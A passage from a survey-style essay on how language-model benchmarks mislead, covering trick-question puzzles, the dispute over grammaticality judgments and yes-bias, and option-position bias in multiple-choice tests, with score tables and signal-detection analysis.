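| GPT-4 | 100% | 86% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| People | 35% | 31% | 48% | 38% | 42% |

The fall from 15% to 5% comes entirely from the worker puzzles. Without them, each of these models scores higher than the one before it, and the jump from davinci-003 to ChatGPT-3.5 grows from 54 to 72 points. On the worker puzzles alone, ChatGPT-3.5 scores lower than babbage.

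The progress from babbage to davinci-003 also doesn't show up in accuracy. Both got every price puzzle wrong, but babbage's answers were all atypical and davinci-003's were all the tempting ones. To give the tempting answer, a model has to pick out the two prices and subtract one from the other, so davinci-003's wrong answers show some understanding of the puzzles. Over all 150 puzzles, the share of tempting answers rose from under 5% for babbage to 21% for curie and 80% for davinci-003, compared with 55% for people.

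The evidence for the jump to ChatGPT-3.5 is weaker than a set of 150 puzzles would suggest. The 50 price puzzles are so alike that davinci-003 got them all wrong and ChatGPT-3.5 got them all right, so they are closer to one observation than to 50. Hagendorff and colleagues also ran the models at temperature zero, which exaggerates the effect of small changes in the probability of each answer.

### How much did written reasoning contribute?

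ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote out a chain of thought in 97% and 85% of their answers, while davinci-003 replied with a short phrase. The prompts may have added to this difference, because the older models received each puzzle between the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" and the chat models didn't. To test how much the reasoning mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues asked davinci-003 to write out its reasoning and told the chat models not to.

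Adding the sentence "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" made davinci-003 reason every time and raised its score from 5% to 28%. Most of the new reasoning was bad, and atypical answers rose from 15% to 43%. The hint also helped more on the price puzzles, where algebra is the natural method and accuracy rose from 0% to 42%, than on the doubling puzzles, where accuracy rose from 12% to 16%. In an earlier experiment with different items, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) used the more neutral "Let's think step by step", and davinci-003 reached only 18%.

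Then the team told the chat models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. GPT-4 fell from 95% to 88%. ChatGPT-3.5's average didn't change significantly, but its score fell from 100% to 80% on the price puzzles and rose from 56% to 88% on the doubling puzzles. The doubling puzzles need only one step back from the end, but when ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning, it often went wrong in a longer calculation.

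GPT-4 led davinci-003 by 90 points with the ordinary prompts, by 83 when neither model wrote out its reasoning, and by 67 when davinci-003 had to write out its reasoning and GPT-4 was allowed to. Written reasoning therefore accounts for between 7 and 23 points of the lead, so most of the lead has some other cause.

### What davinci-003 learned from solved examples

Hagendorff and colleagues suspected that the chat models had seen similar puzzles in training. To test whether such exposure could raise accuracy, they gave davinci-003 solved examples of the same kind of puzzle before each new one. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on the worker puzzles after two examples, from 12% to 92% on the doubling puzzles after seven, and from 0% to 78% on the price puzzles after 30.

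They describe this as developing the model's intuition, but davinci-003 may have learned something much narrower. It could solve every worker puzzle by repeating the stated time, every doubling puzzle by subtracting one from the total, and every price puzzle by halving a difference. The test had no control items to catch a model applying these rules blindly. A control item might describe a colony that grows by the same number of bats each day, so that the cave really is half full after 30 days.

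Hagendorff and Fabi had come close to such a control when they took the traps out of the puzzles, and their results showed that davinci-003 could do the arithmetic. It got 100% of the price puzzles right once the phrase "more than" was removed, which left only a subtraction. It got 98% of the doubling puzzles right once nothing doubled in them, and 86% of the worker puzzles once the pattern of repeated numbers was broken.

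In the simplified price and doubling puzzles, however, the tempting wrong answer to the original puzzle is correct. Davinci-003 seems to have subtracted or halved in both versions, so it scored almost zero on the originals and almost full marks on the simplified ones. On an equal mixture of the two, it would have scored about 50%.

### Fifty questions that all contain a mistake

On the semantic illusions, the share of correct answers never fell. It rose slowly from 0% for GPT-1 to 18% for davinci-003, then jumped to 74% for ChatGPT-3.5 and 88% for GPT-4. People answered 26% correctly. Copying a word from the question doesn't give the right answer here, so the weak models had no accidental successes that stronger models could lose. Davinci-003 gave the tempting answer 72% of the time, although it had the relevant knowledge.

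All 50 questions contain a false assumption, so the results can't show whether ChatGPT-3.5 became better at spotting mistakes or just more likely to object. Hagendorff and colleagues interpret the new models' success as better detection of false assumptions, but testing that would also require questions with no false assumption, such as who designed the Sagrada Família in Barcelona.

The same problem affects the attempts to improve davinci-003. Asking it to check the question for invalid assumptions raised its score from 18% to 54%, and showing it ten solved illusions raised the score above 64%. Both prompts indicate that the question probably contains a mistake. The model still has to find the mistake, so objecting to every question wouldn't be enough to score well, but this hint makes the mistake much easier to find.

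### Size, chat training or familiar puzzles?

Model size probably does not explain the jump to ChatGPT-3.5. Hagendorff and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT-3.5 is davinci-003 fine-tuned for chat, so the two are probably about the same size. Size may have contributed to the further rise to GPT-4, which has a new base model.

Familiarity could explain much of the gain on the arithmetic puzzles, since a few examples were enough to change davinci-003's scores greatly. It less easily explains ChatGPT-3.5's 24% on the worker puzzles, because the original worker puzzle comes from the same famous test as the other two. It also explains little of the gain on the semantic illusions, which are too varied for the solution to one to work on another.

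The remaining explanation is chat training. OpenAI had already used human feedback on davinci-003, but for ChatGPT it added conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant. Hagendorff and Fabi point out that people rarely answer a question by disputing it, so a model that continues text in the usual way will tend to answer it as asked. Training on conversations with a helpful assistant could well change that.

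This seems the best explanation for the semantic illusions, and it would mean that much of the jump came from a change in how the model used facts it had already learned. For the arithmetic puzzles, it's unclear how much of the jump came from chat training and how much from familiarity with the puzzles. To find out, researchers would need OpenAI to disclose what was in the training data.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

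A model may answer a famous puzzle correctly but give an explanation that makes no sense. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, gave seven models 12 classic reasoning problems, ten times each, and checked the reasoning as well as the answer. GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 33% of the time and GPT-4 81%. Counting only right answers with sound reasoning lowered the scores to 29% and 69%, and narrowed the gap between the two models from about 48 points to 40.

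GPT-4 answered one problem correctly in all ten runs but used faulty reasoning every time, and this problem accounted for most of its right answers with unsound reasoning. In the Monty Hall problem, the smallest Llama 2 model correctly told the player to switch doors in eight of ten runs, but its reasoning was usually wrong. The answer is so well known that a model can learn it without learning the argument for it.

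GPT-3.5's errors in this study differed from davinci-003's. About two-thirds of them were not mistakes that people typically make. Evidently, a model can make typical human mistakes on one set of problems and other kinds of mistakes on another.

### Famous puzzles made easy

A model that answers a famous puzzle by recalling its solution should go wrong when the puzzle is changed so that the solution no longer fits. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, though proving it takes some mathematics. In the edited version, there are 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, so each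 purple one can meet a yellow one, and then all of them are maroon.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% |
| o1 | 87% | 60% |
| o3 | 88% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% |

All four models did worse on the easy versions than on the famous puzzles. The reasoning model o3 beat GPT-4o by 12 points on the famous puzzles and by 55 on the easy versions, so a test with only the famous puzzles would have missed most of the improvement.

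Part of that jump comes from o3 being less misled by memory of the original puzzles. Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles in a new setting with the same logic, replacing the chameleons with football fans. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52% and o3's from 75% to 80%, so o3's lead shrank from 42 points to 28. GPT-4o could solve many of these problems when the wording didn't resemble the original.

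Extended reasoning doesn't always prevent errors on trick questions. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle in which the first pair is "permanently infertile". A model without extended reasoning answered that the population would stay the same. The reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions.

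Test designers also need to check that altered puzzles have solutions. Malek and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Shojaee and colleagues, which reported that reasoning models fail completely beyond a certain level of puzzle complexity. Critics found that some of the study's puzzles were unsolvable. No model can earn a point on such a puzzle unless the scoring key accepts "impossible" as an answer.

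### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) used 30 riddles from the internet and found that removing the trick revealed a large jump in scores in one model family and none in another. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which counting the days is enough to explain.

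Nine models answered without extended reasoning, and 100 people took the same test. The researchers recorded whether each answer was right and whether it relied on a trick interpretation. In the table, a trick interpretation counts as a "yes" in calculating d' and c.

| Respondent | Original riddles | Altered riddles | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 47% | 1.36 | −0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 44% | 0.98 | −0.97 |
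| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 30% | 1.23 | −1.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 48% | 1.59 | −1.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 91% | 3.80 | −0.08 |
| People | 51% | 81% | 1.53 | +0.43 |

GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-4.1 on either the original or the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored one point higher than its predecessor on the originals and 43 points higher on the altered ones, and almost none of the bias towards tricks remained.

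Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people adapt their reasoning to the problem more flexibly than models do. That holds for most of the models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as sensitive as people to whether a riddle had a trick. The main difference was bias, as Gemini treated too many riddles as having a trick and people treated too few that way. The sensitivity estimates (d') are rough because a few of the original riddles have literal answers.

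Memorization seems to partly explain the models' bias. Given the first 40% of each riddle, the best two models completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

### How the newest models do on trick questions

Extended reasoning adds little on some newer trick questions. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) asks, for example, whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. GPT-4o got 40% of the 100 questions right and GPT-5.4 got 71%. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score only to 74%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, got 80%. As with ChatGPT-3.5, most of the improvement between generations came from something other than reasoning before answering.

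Growth puzzles like the one about the bats were the easiest category, with an average score of 95%. GPT-4o got 87% of these right but none of the questions like the one about the rental car. Tang suggests that the models' training data contained many growth puzzles, which fits the idea that familiarity made the Cognitive Reflection Test easy. Each category has only five questions, so the difference is only suggestive. Every question also contains a trap, so the test can't show how often a model would recommend driving when walking was fine.

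By November 2026, the best models had almost stopped making mistakes of this kind on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong. They include text puzzles and questions about images, in groups of four close variants. The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right. These five averaged 86% when a group counted only if the model answered all four variants correctly four times each.

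That drop is smaller than it looks. A model that was right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual errors therefore cluster in particular groups of questions. Visual perception accounts for 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models, and extra reasoning helps much less with images than with text. The test's questions were also selected based on certain models' mistakes, which puts those models at a disadvantage and may exaggerate the progress from them to their successors.

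## Grammaticality judgments and the dispute over a bias towards yes

Every semantic illusion in the last section contained a mistake. A grammar test can instead use equal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Linguists ask a speaker whether each sentence is well formed and treat the answer, called a grammaticality judgment, as evidence of the rules the speaker has learned.

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The models were right 56% to 59% of the time and answered "yes" to three-quarters of the questions. Another team then tested two of the same models with a different method and found almost perfect scores.

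### Eighty sentences, ten times each

The test covers eight grammatical phenomena, such as the order of adjectives and clauses nested inside other clauses, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. One of the ungrammatical sentences has a verb for a trophy, which "was stolen later", but none for the athlete mentioned in the middle. Dentella and colleagues asked each model ten times whether each sentence was grammatically correct in English. They tested davinci-002 in November 2022, davinci-003 in January 2023 and ChatGPT in February 2023.

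In the table, the first two columns are the published results, and the others follow from them because half of the sentences were grammatical.

| Model | Correct | Said "yes" | Accepted grammatical sentences | Accepted ungrammatical sentences | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% | 0.64 | −1.30 |
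| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% | 0.45 | −0.69 |

The three models differed greatly in bias but little in sensitivity, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. From davinci-002 to davinci-003, accuracy would have risen 26 points on a test with only grammatical sentences and fallen about 33 points on a test with only ungrammatical ones.

Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models were not sensitive to the grammatical violations, partly because none of them did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. But 50% is the wrong standard for a model with a strong bias towards "yes". If davinci-003 had said "yes" 89% of the time regardless of grammar, it would have rejected 11% of the ungrammatical sentences, and it actually rejected about 16%. Overall accuracy was also slightly but significantly above chance, so the models had some weak sensitivity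 to the violations.

The 80 human participants, all native speakers, did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and much better on ungrammatical ones. They also changed their answers less and became more accurate as the sentences were repeated. The models gave their less common answer to a sentence 1.84 times out of ten on average. Davinci-003 was the most stable, but Dentella and colleagues point out that this was probably a result of its bias, since a model that always says "yes" gives the same answer every time. Counting only each model's most frequent answer to each sentence didn't remove the bias, and the share of "yes" answers rose from 75% to 85%.

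A model could fail this test because it doesn't understand the question. Dentella and colleagues reply that the models gave no error messages or warnings that they couldn't do the task. That is weak evidence, because a language model can answer a question it has misunderstood. They also argue that if critics can dismiss any test that models fail as unsuitable, nobody can refute the claim that models have human-like language abilities. This argument is better, but it is unconvincing if the same knowledge can be measured without asking a question.

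### How minimal pairs remove a preference for yes

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure based on minimal pairs. They paired each of Dentella's sentences with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, then checked which of the two the model assigned the higher probability.

A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the sentence. In the pair "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", "The dogs" contributes the same amount to both sentences, so the comparison depends on the last word. The model passes if it gives "bark" a higher probability than "barks".

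To see what happens to a response bias, suppose that a model's inclination to accept a sentence is g + b. Here g is its evidence that the sentence is grammatical, and b is a pull towards "yes" that is the same for every sentence. The model says "yes" whenever the sum is above zero. If b is large, it accepts both sentences in a pair and gets exactly one right, however much their values of g differ. In a comparison, the model prefers the first sentence if

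g₁ + b > g₂ + b.

The two b's cancel, so only the evidence matters. Comparing sentence probabilities avoids the bias even more directly, because it requires no "yes" or "no" answer. Other preferences can remain, though. A model might still assign a higher probability to "bark" because the word is more common than "barks".

On this measure, davinci-002 and davinci-003 scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, which involves nested clauses. People also did badly on centre embedding, with 47.1% correct. The size of the probability difference predicted which sentences people would accept, with correlations of about 0.7.

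Removing the bias can't explain most of this improvement. With the sensitivity in the table above, davinci-002 would be right only 63% of the time, and davinci-003 67%, when choosing between two unrelated sentences, one grammatical and one not. The rest of the gain must have other causes. The sentences in a minimal pair are nearly identical, which makes a small difference in grammar easier to detect, and the model doesn't have to understand a question or report a verdict.

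Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. Some participants accepted "themselves" as a singular pronoun, which Dentella's team had marked as ungrammatical, and 43% accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work". These people may speak a slightly different English. If so, part of the apparent bias towards "yes", in people or in models, is reasonable judgment.

Finally, Hu and colleagues repeated the original task with the instructions the human participants had received, which asked for C if the sentence was correct and N if it wasn't. The bias towards accepting sentences disappeared in every model except davinci-002. Davinci-002 and davinci-003 still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people.

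Davinci-003 lost its bias without becoming much more accurate, as expected from its low d'. The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo is more surprising, because the closely related ChatGPT had scored only 57% with the open question. The new answer format may have helped, but the model version was also different, and the original sentences were online by then.

### Should a model have to judge one sentence at a time?

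In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued that Hu et al. had held models and people to different standards. People judged single sentences, while models only had to prefer one sentence of a pair. More than half of the sentences in the new test had not appeared in the original one. The claim that the models were human-like also rested on comparing human judgments with model probabilities, although Hu herself had shown that prompting and probabilities give different results.

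To put the models in the same position as people, Leivada and colleagues looked for a cut-off in surprisal that would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability, so it is higher for less likely sentences. The best cut-off classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci-002 and 58% for davinci-003, almost the same accuracy as in the original study.

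These scores come from the same probabilities that gave nearly perfect results when sentences were compared in pairs. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a short pair has surprisals of 30 for the grammatical sentence and 36 for the ungrammatical one, and a long pair has 80 and 85. The model assigns the grammatical sentence the lower surprisal in both pairs, but no single cut-off separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, because the long grammatical sentence has a higher surprisal than the short ungrammatical one.

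Every extra word adds to a sentence's total surprisal, and so do rare words and descriptions of unlikely events. A cut-off on total surprisal is therefore a poor test of whether a model knows grammar, and we should expect the low score even from a model that knows it well. But Leivada and colleagues are right that choosing the better of two sentences is easier than judging one, and that success with pairs doesn't show that a model can make the judgments people make.

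The human task may also have been easier than it looks. Each person saw only one phenomenon, in ten sentences repeated ten times in random order, half of them grammatical. This gave people many chances to compare grammatical and ungrammatical examples of the same construction, which may be one reason they improved. The models got all eight phenomena mixed together.

Leivada and colleagues also objected to how Hu's team coded some answers. One model, asked to reply with C or N, wrote a sentence about meeting "John and Karen C", which the team counted as a correct C. It clearly shouldn't have, since we would think a person who gave that answer had misunderstood the task.

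*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* offers a way to judge single sentences without prompts or probabilities. Li and Kim (2026) averaged a model's internal activity over grammatical sentences and over ungrammatical ones, then used the difference between the two averages to classify new sentences. They tried this on 25 open models with several sets of sentences, including Dentella's and Hu's.

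They found a clear separation between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which carried over to other grammatical phenomena and, to some degree, to other languages. Differences in plausibility and similar properties didn't fully explain it. The usual caution about probes applies, but the result makes it hard to argue that models distinguish the two kinds of sentence only when they are presented side by side.

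### Skill at taking the test

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) had already compared the two kinds of measurement on six models, including davinci-002 and davinci-003. For example, they checked directly whether a model gave "arrow" a higher probability than "interview" after "The archer released the". Then they asked the model which of the two words was more likely to come next.

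Direct measurement nearly always gave the best scores, though the davinci models did relatively well when asked about sentences like the one about the archer. On grammar, every model that scored above chance did better when the prompt showed both sentences than when it showed one and asked for "yes" or "no". Direct measurement and prompting agreed less as the question in the prompt became less like predicting the next word.

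Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test can't establish that a model lacks the knowledge it tests. They contrast this with the linguist Roni Katzir's view that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence because a model, unlike a tired or distracted person, gains nothing from more time. They respond that models can correct errors when they see examples or write out their reasoning, so something other than missing knowledge must have caused some of those errors.

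Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether this matters more for weaker models. Developmental psychologists use "task demands" to mean difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested. A young child may know the answer but not understand the question, so an older child with the same knowledge will look more advanced.

They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned. For grammar, one method compared the probabilities of two sentences. The other asked the model for the number of the better sentence, with each pair shown in both orders. Neither method asked for a "yes" or "no", so a bias towards "yes" couldn't explain a difference between their results. But a bias towards the first sentence could, because a model that always answered "1" would score 50% on the second method whatever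 it knew about grammar.

The difference between the methods was larger for smaller models on grammar, on predicting the last word of a passage, and on completing patterns of digits. For the digit patterns, the demanding method was to produce the answer instead of choosing it. The result for grammar was only just significant (p = 0.046), and two of the five model families showed little change with size. The effect was not significant on the trick questions of Hagendorff and colleagues.

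Hu and Frank also followed one model, OLMo 7B, through its training. When they measured word prediction directly, scores quickly reached a high level and stayed there. When they asked the model which word came next, scores kept rising for much longer. A researcher with only the prompted scores would have concluded that the ability appeared later and improved more in the second half of training.

Part of a gap between generations may therefore come from differences in test-taking skill. GPT-4 did much better than davinci-003 when they had to answer C or N, but davinci-003 already preferred the grammatical sentence in nearly every minimal pair outside centre embedding. That left GPT-4 little room to improve on those pairs, so much of its advantage probably came from understanding the instruction and applying its grammatical knowledge when answering.

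It is impossible to say how much, because the team had no probabilities for GPT-4. OpenAI didn't provide them for its chat models, and it restricted access to them for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted. Hu and Frank's evidence is also limited to size and training time within a model family, whereas successive GPT models differ in instruction tuning too. That tuning could plausibly affect test-taking even more, as it seems to have done for PaLM.

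### Who kissed whom?

The second round of the dispute was about comprehension. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, posted in 2023 and published in 2024, Dentella and a larger team asked seven models questions about short statements. In one item, Mary kissed Cleo and Alice, and the expected answer to whether Mary was kissed is "no". People got about 90% right and did better than the models.

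Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, argued that the study had overestimated people and underestimated models. They repeated the test with 120 people, half of whom couldn't look back at the statements when they saw the question.

| Respondent | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, able to reread | 85.2% |
| People, unable to reread | 73.0% |
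| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| o1-mini | 100% |

The journal version, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), adds that GPT-5 also got everything right. Both versions treat the condition without rereading as the better test of human comprehension, since people normally hear a sentence once. But models can always look back at the whole text, and when people could too, they did better than Falcon and GPT-4. The claim in the title therefore depends on which human score one uses when the comparison is with Falcon or GPT-4, but not when it is with o1-mini or GPT-5.

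Rakshit and colleagues attribute the difference between their 85% and the original 90% to very easy check questions that the first study included in its average. These made up 5% of the trials. Even if everyone got them right, they would raise 85.2% only to 85.9%, which leaves most of the difference unexplained.

Their objection to the items is stronger. In 40% of them, the action was one people often return, such as a kiss or a hug. The statements don't rule out that somebody kissed Mary, so "no" is correct only if the reader assumes that whatever isn't mentioned didn't happen. People and the two weakest models made more errors on these items.

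The same assumption affected the coding of the models' longer answers. In one item, Mary hugs both John and Molly, and the question is whether Molly hugged John. A model answered that there wasn't enough information to tell, and the original team marked this wrong, much as Strachan and colleagues did with GPT-4's cautious answers about faux pas. Other decisions look like plain mistakes, such as giving no credit to a model that correctly said who had laughed at Andrew.

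For the preprint, two coders rechecked the answers and judged that 25% had been scored ungenerously or incorrectly. For the journal version, Rakshit and colleagues had 350 people judge the 840 answers, at least five per item, and overturned the original coding when at least 80% of an item's judges disagreed with it. This changed 191 answers from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, which would raise the models' average by about 16 points.

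The new coding isn't clearly a better standard, however. At the 80% threshold, people confirmed the original coding for only about a third of the answers, and for another 38% they didn't agree enough to confirm or reject it. Many of these answers have no obvious score, so a difference of a few points between models on this part of the test means little.

Goldberg and colleagues also asked people to rate seven sentences that Dentella's team had used to illustrate the models' failures in grammar. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave the ungrammatical "The key to the drawers are on the table" an average of 4.7. They gave a grammatical sentence with two nested clauses 1.4. Taking 4 as the midpoint, the average person disagreed with the answer key on five of the seven sentences. (The journal version counts six because it puts the midpoint at 3.5.)

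In the journal version, the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's was 0.60. When told to answer as an expert in formal syntax, GPT-4o matched the answer key on five of the seven sentences. Seven sentences are too few for a reliable comparison, but they show that agreeing with linguists and agreeing with ordinary speakers can be different goals.

### What the two sides agree on

Both teams found that davinci-002 and davinci-003 did little better than chance when asked whether a sentence was grammatical. Both also accept that probabilities and prompted answers measure different things, and Hu's criticism and Leivada's reply both rely on this premise. Neither team disputes that people's judgments vary, but Dentella's team attributes much of the variation to lapses, while Hu's team attributes more of it to real differences between speakers.

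The two sides still disagree about which measurement should count. Dentella's side holds that a model with human-like language should be able to say whether a sentence is acceptable, as people can. Hu's side considers this a separate skill, which a model can lack and still know the grammar. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) supports Hu's side by arguing more generally that researchers need a reason to apply human standards to a model, whose competence may take a different form.

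Rakshit and colleagues end by proposing that researchers say in advance whether they are testing strict logic, human-like comprehension or sensitivity to what a speaker probably means, because the same answer can be right for one and wrong for another. Both sides of the dispute could probably accept this proposal.

### Models that lean towards no

Language models don't always lean towards "yes" as they did in Dentella's study. GPT-3.5 leaned the other way on the true-or-false tests described earlier. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* shows how much the bias can vary with language and question format, using 1.1 million replies from eight recent models in six languages. Its questions are about moral stories instead of grammar.

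The study used opposite wordings of each question, such as whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. On plain yes-or-no questions, every model leaned towards "no" in every language. On average, models were 22 percentage points less likely to take a given position when the question named that position than when it named the opposite. The size of this effect depended mostly on the combination of model and language, so a correction calculated for a model in English may not suit the same model in Japanese.

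Negative questions also make "yes" and "no" ambiguous. Asked "Do you not agree?", an English speaker who disagrees can say either word, while a Japanese speaker would normally say "yes" to confirm the negative. When the researchers interpreted the first word of each reply by a fixed rule, their reading contradicted the rest of the reply 31% of the time after negative questions, compared with 3% after plain ones. The models' full sentences expressed much the same judgments after both kinds of question. Some apparent response bias can therefore come from how researchers score "yes".

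These biases can also make progress look like decline. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* includes medical research questions with the answer options "yes", "no" and "maybe", and "yes" is correct disproportionately often. Many models lean towards "yes" or "maybe", which raises their scores. The newer models tend to have a weaker bias towards "yes" and score lower as a result.

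## Multiple-choice tests: option position and answers found without the question

A model can gain points on any multiple-choice test by favouring a letter or list position that is correct more often than the others, just as it can by favouring "yes" on the Swedish medical questions. It can also beat chance by reading only the options and picking the one that looks most like a right answer.

### One test, several answer keys

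Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested models on MMLU exam questions with every right answer moved to A, then to B, C and D. LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, scored 68.2% when the right answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest when the right answer was always C (74.2%) and lowest when it was always D (60.9%).

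A score on a mixed key is a weighted average of the scores for the four letters. The table shows what the two models would score on the same questions with different keys, calculated this way.

| Where the right answers are | LLaMA-30B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% at each letter | 53.4% | 67.2% | 13.8 points |
| 40% at A, 20% at each other letter | 56.4% | 66.8% | 10.5 points |
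| 70% at A, 10% at each other letter | 62.3% | 66.1% | 3.8 points |
| All at A | 68.2% | 65.3% | −2.9 points |
| All at C | 50.1% | 74.2% | 24.1 points |

Some tests have uneven answer keys. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) studied 11,990 official exam questions for Ukrainian judges, in which A is correct 28.9% of the time and D 21.5%. On a subset of these, with the questions hidden, the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time. Its score of 29.2% looks slightly better than guessing, but that habit alone would have given it a score of 28.7%.

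Test writers who use language models may also get an uneven answer key without noticing. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, asked models to write multiple-choice questions. Gemini models tended to put the right answer at B or C, Llama models often put it at A, and almost all the models used D too rarely.

The most extreme case is GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that the dataset's source file always lists the right answer first, so a model that always answers A gets full marks if a researcher forgets to shuffle the options. The people in that study saw the unshuffled options and chose the first one 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other tests. Since the first option was always right, 38.2% is also their accuracy, and people who knew some of the answers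 would have produced it without any bias. The paper treats the difference as a possible position bias.

### Preferring a letter or preferring a place

Option A normally comes first, so a model that often chooses it may be biased toward either the letter or the position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by changing or removing the letters. They measured bias as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the four letters, which was 5.5 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU. Shuffling the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, lowered it only to 5.1. Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option lowered it to 1.0, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias was mainly toward certain letters.

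Other models, including LLaMA-30B, still clearly preferred certain positions without the option letters. The 20 models had no common preference for one letter, and preferences differed even between models of different sizes trained on the same data. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order didn't reduce its bias, and asking it to reason step by step reduced the bias only to 4.5 points.

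The newer models in Ovcharov's study tended to avoid the first option, and did so just as much when he labelled the options with digits or Cyrillic letters. This suggests that the option's position matters, though the models could also be avoiding whichever label normally comes first in a series, such as A or 1, which only a test with shuffled labels can rule out.

### Two GPT generations in their best and worst orders

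In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) compared davinci-003 with GPT-4. They used the right answers to look for the order of options that would make each model fail a question and the order that would make it succeed. The table gives the resulting ranges and GPT-4's lead, which is calculated from them.

| Test | davinci-003, worst to best | GPT-4, worst to best | Lead, usual order | Lead, worst orders | Lead, best orders |
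|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 48.3–91.4% | 71.7–94.6% | 12.0 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Logical deduction | 24.6–98.7% | 84.2–97.3% | 28.3 | 59.6 | −1.4 |
| Abstract algebra | 2.0–72.0% | 27.0–80.0% | 24.0 | 25.0 | 8.0 |
| School chemistry | 16.3–82.8% | 48.3–90.1% | 27.1 | 32.0 | 7.3 |
| Professional law | 23.7–74.3% | 53.4–78.2% | 17.5 | 29.7 | 3.9 |

Scoring by the worst order is all-or-nothing, since a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in every order. This scoring widened GPT-4's lead on all five tests, while scoring by the best order nearly removed the lead. Neither score fairly estimates ability, because a model that always answers A would get 0% in the worst orders and 100% in the best. The ranges between the worst and best scores do show that davinci-003's answers were much less stable than GPT-4's.

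Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that option order matters when a model rates two or three options about equally likely. In their data, the tests with the most errors also had the widest ranges of scores across orders. Some of this overlap is inevitable, because a question that a model gets right in every order can't add to the errors or the range. Better evidence is that the effect was strongest when the model's top two options were first and last in the list, and weakest when they were next to each other. Similarly, when Zheng and colleagues corrected for a model's preference, the answers that changed were mostly low-confidence ones, and the new answer was usually the model's second choice.

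### What the remedies cost

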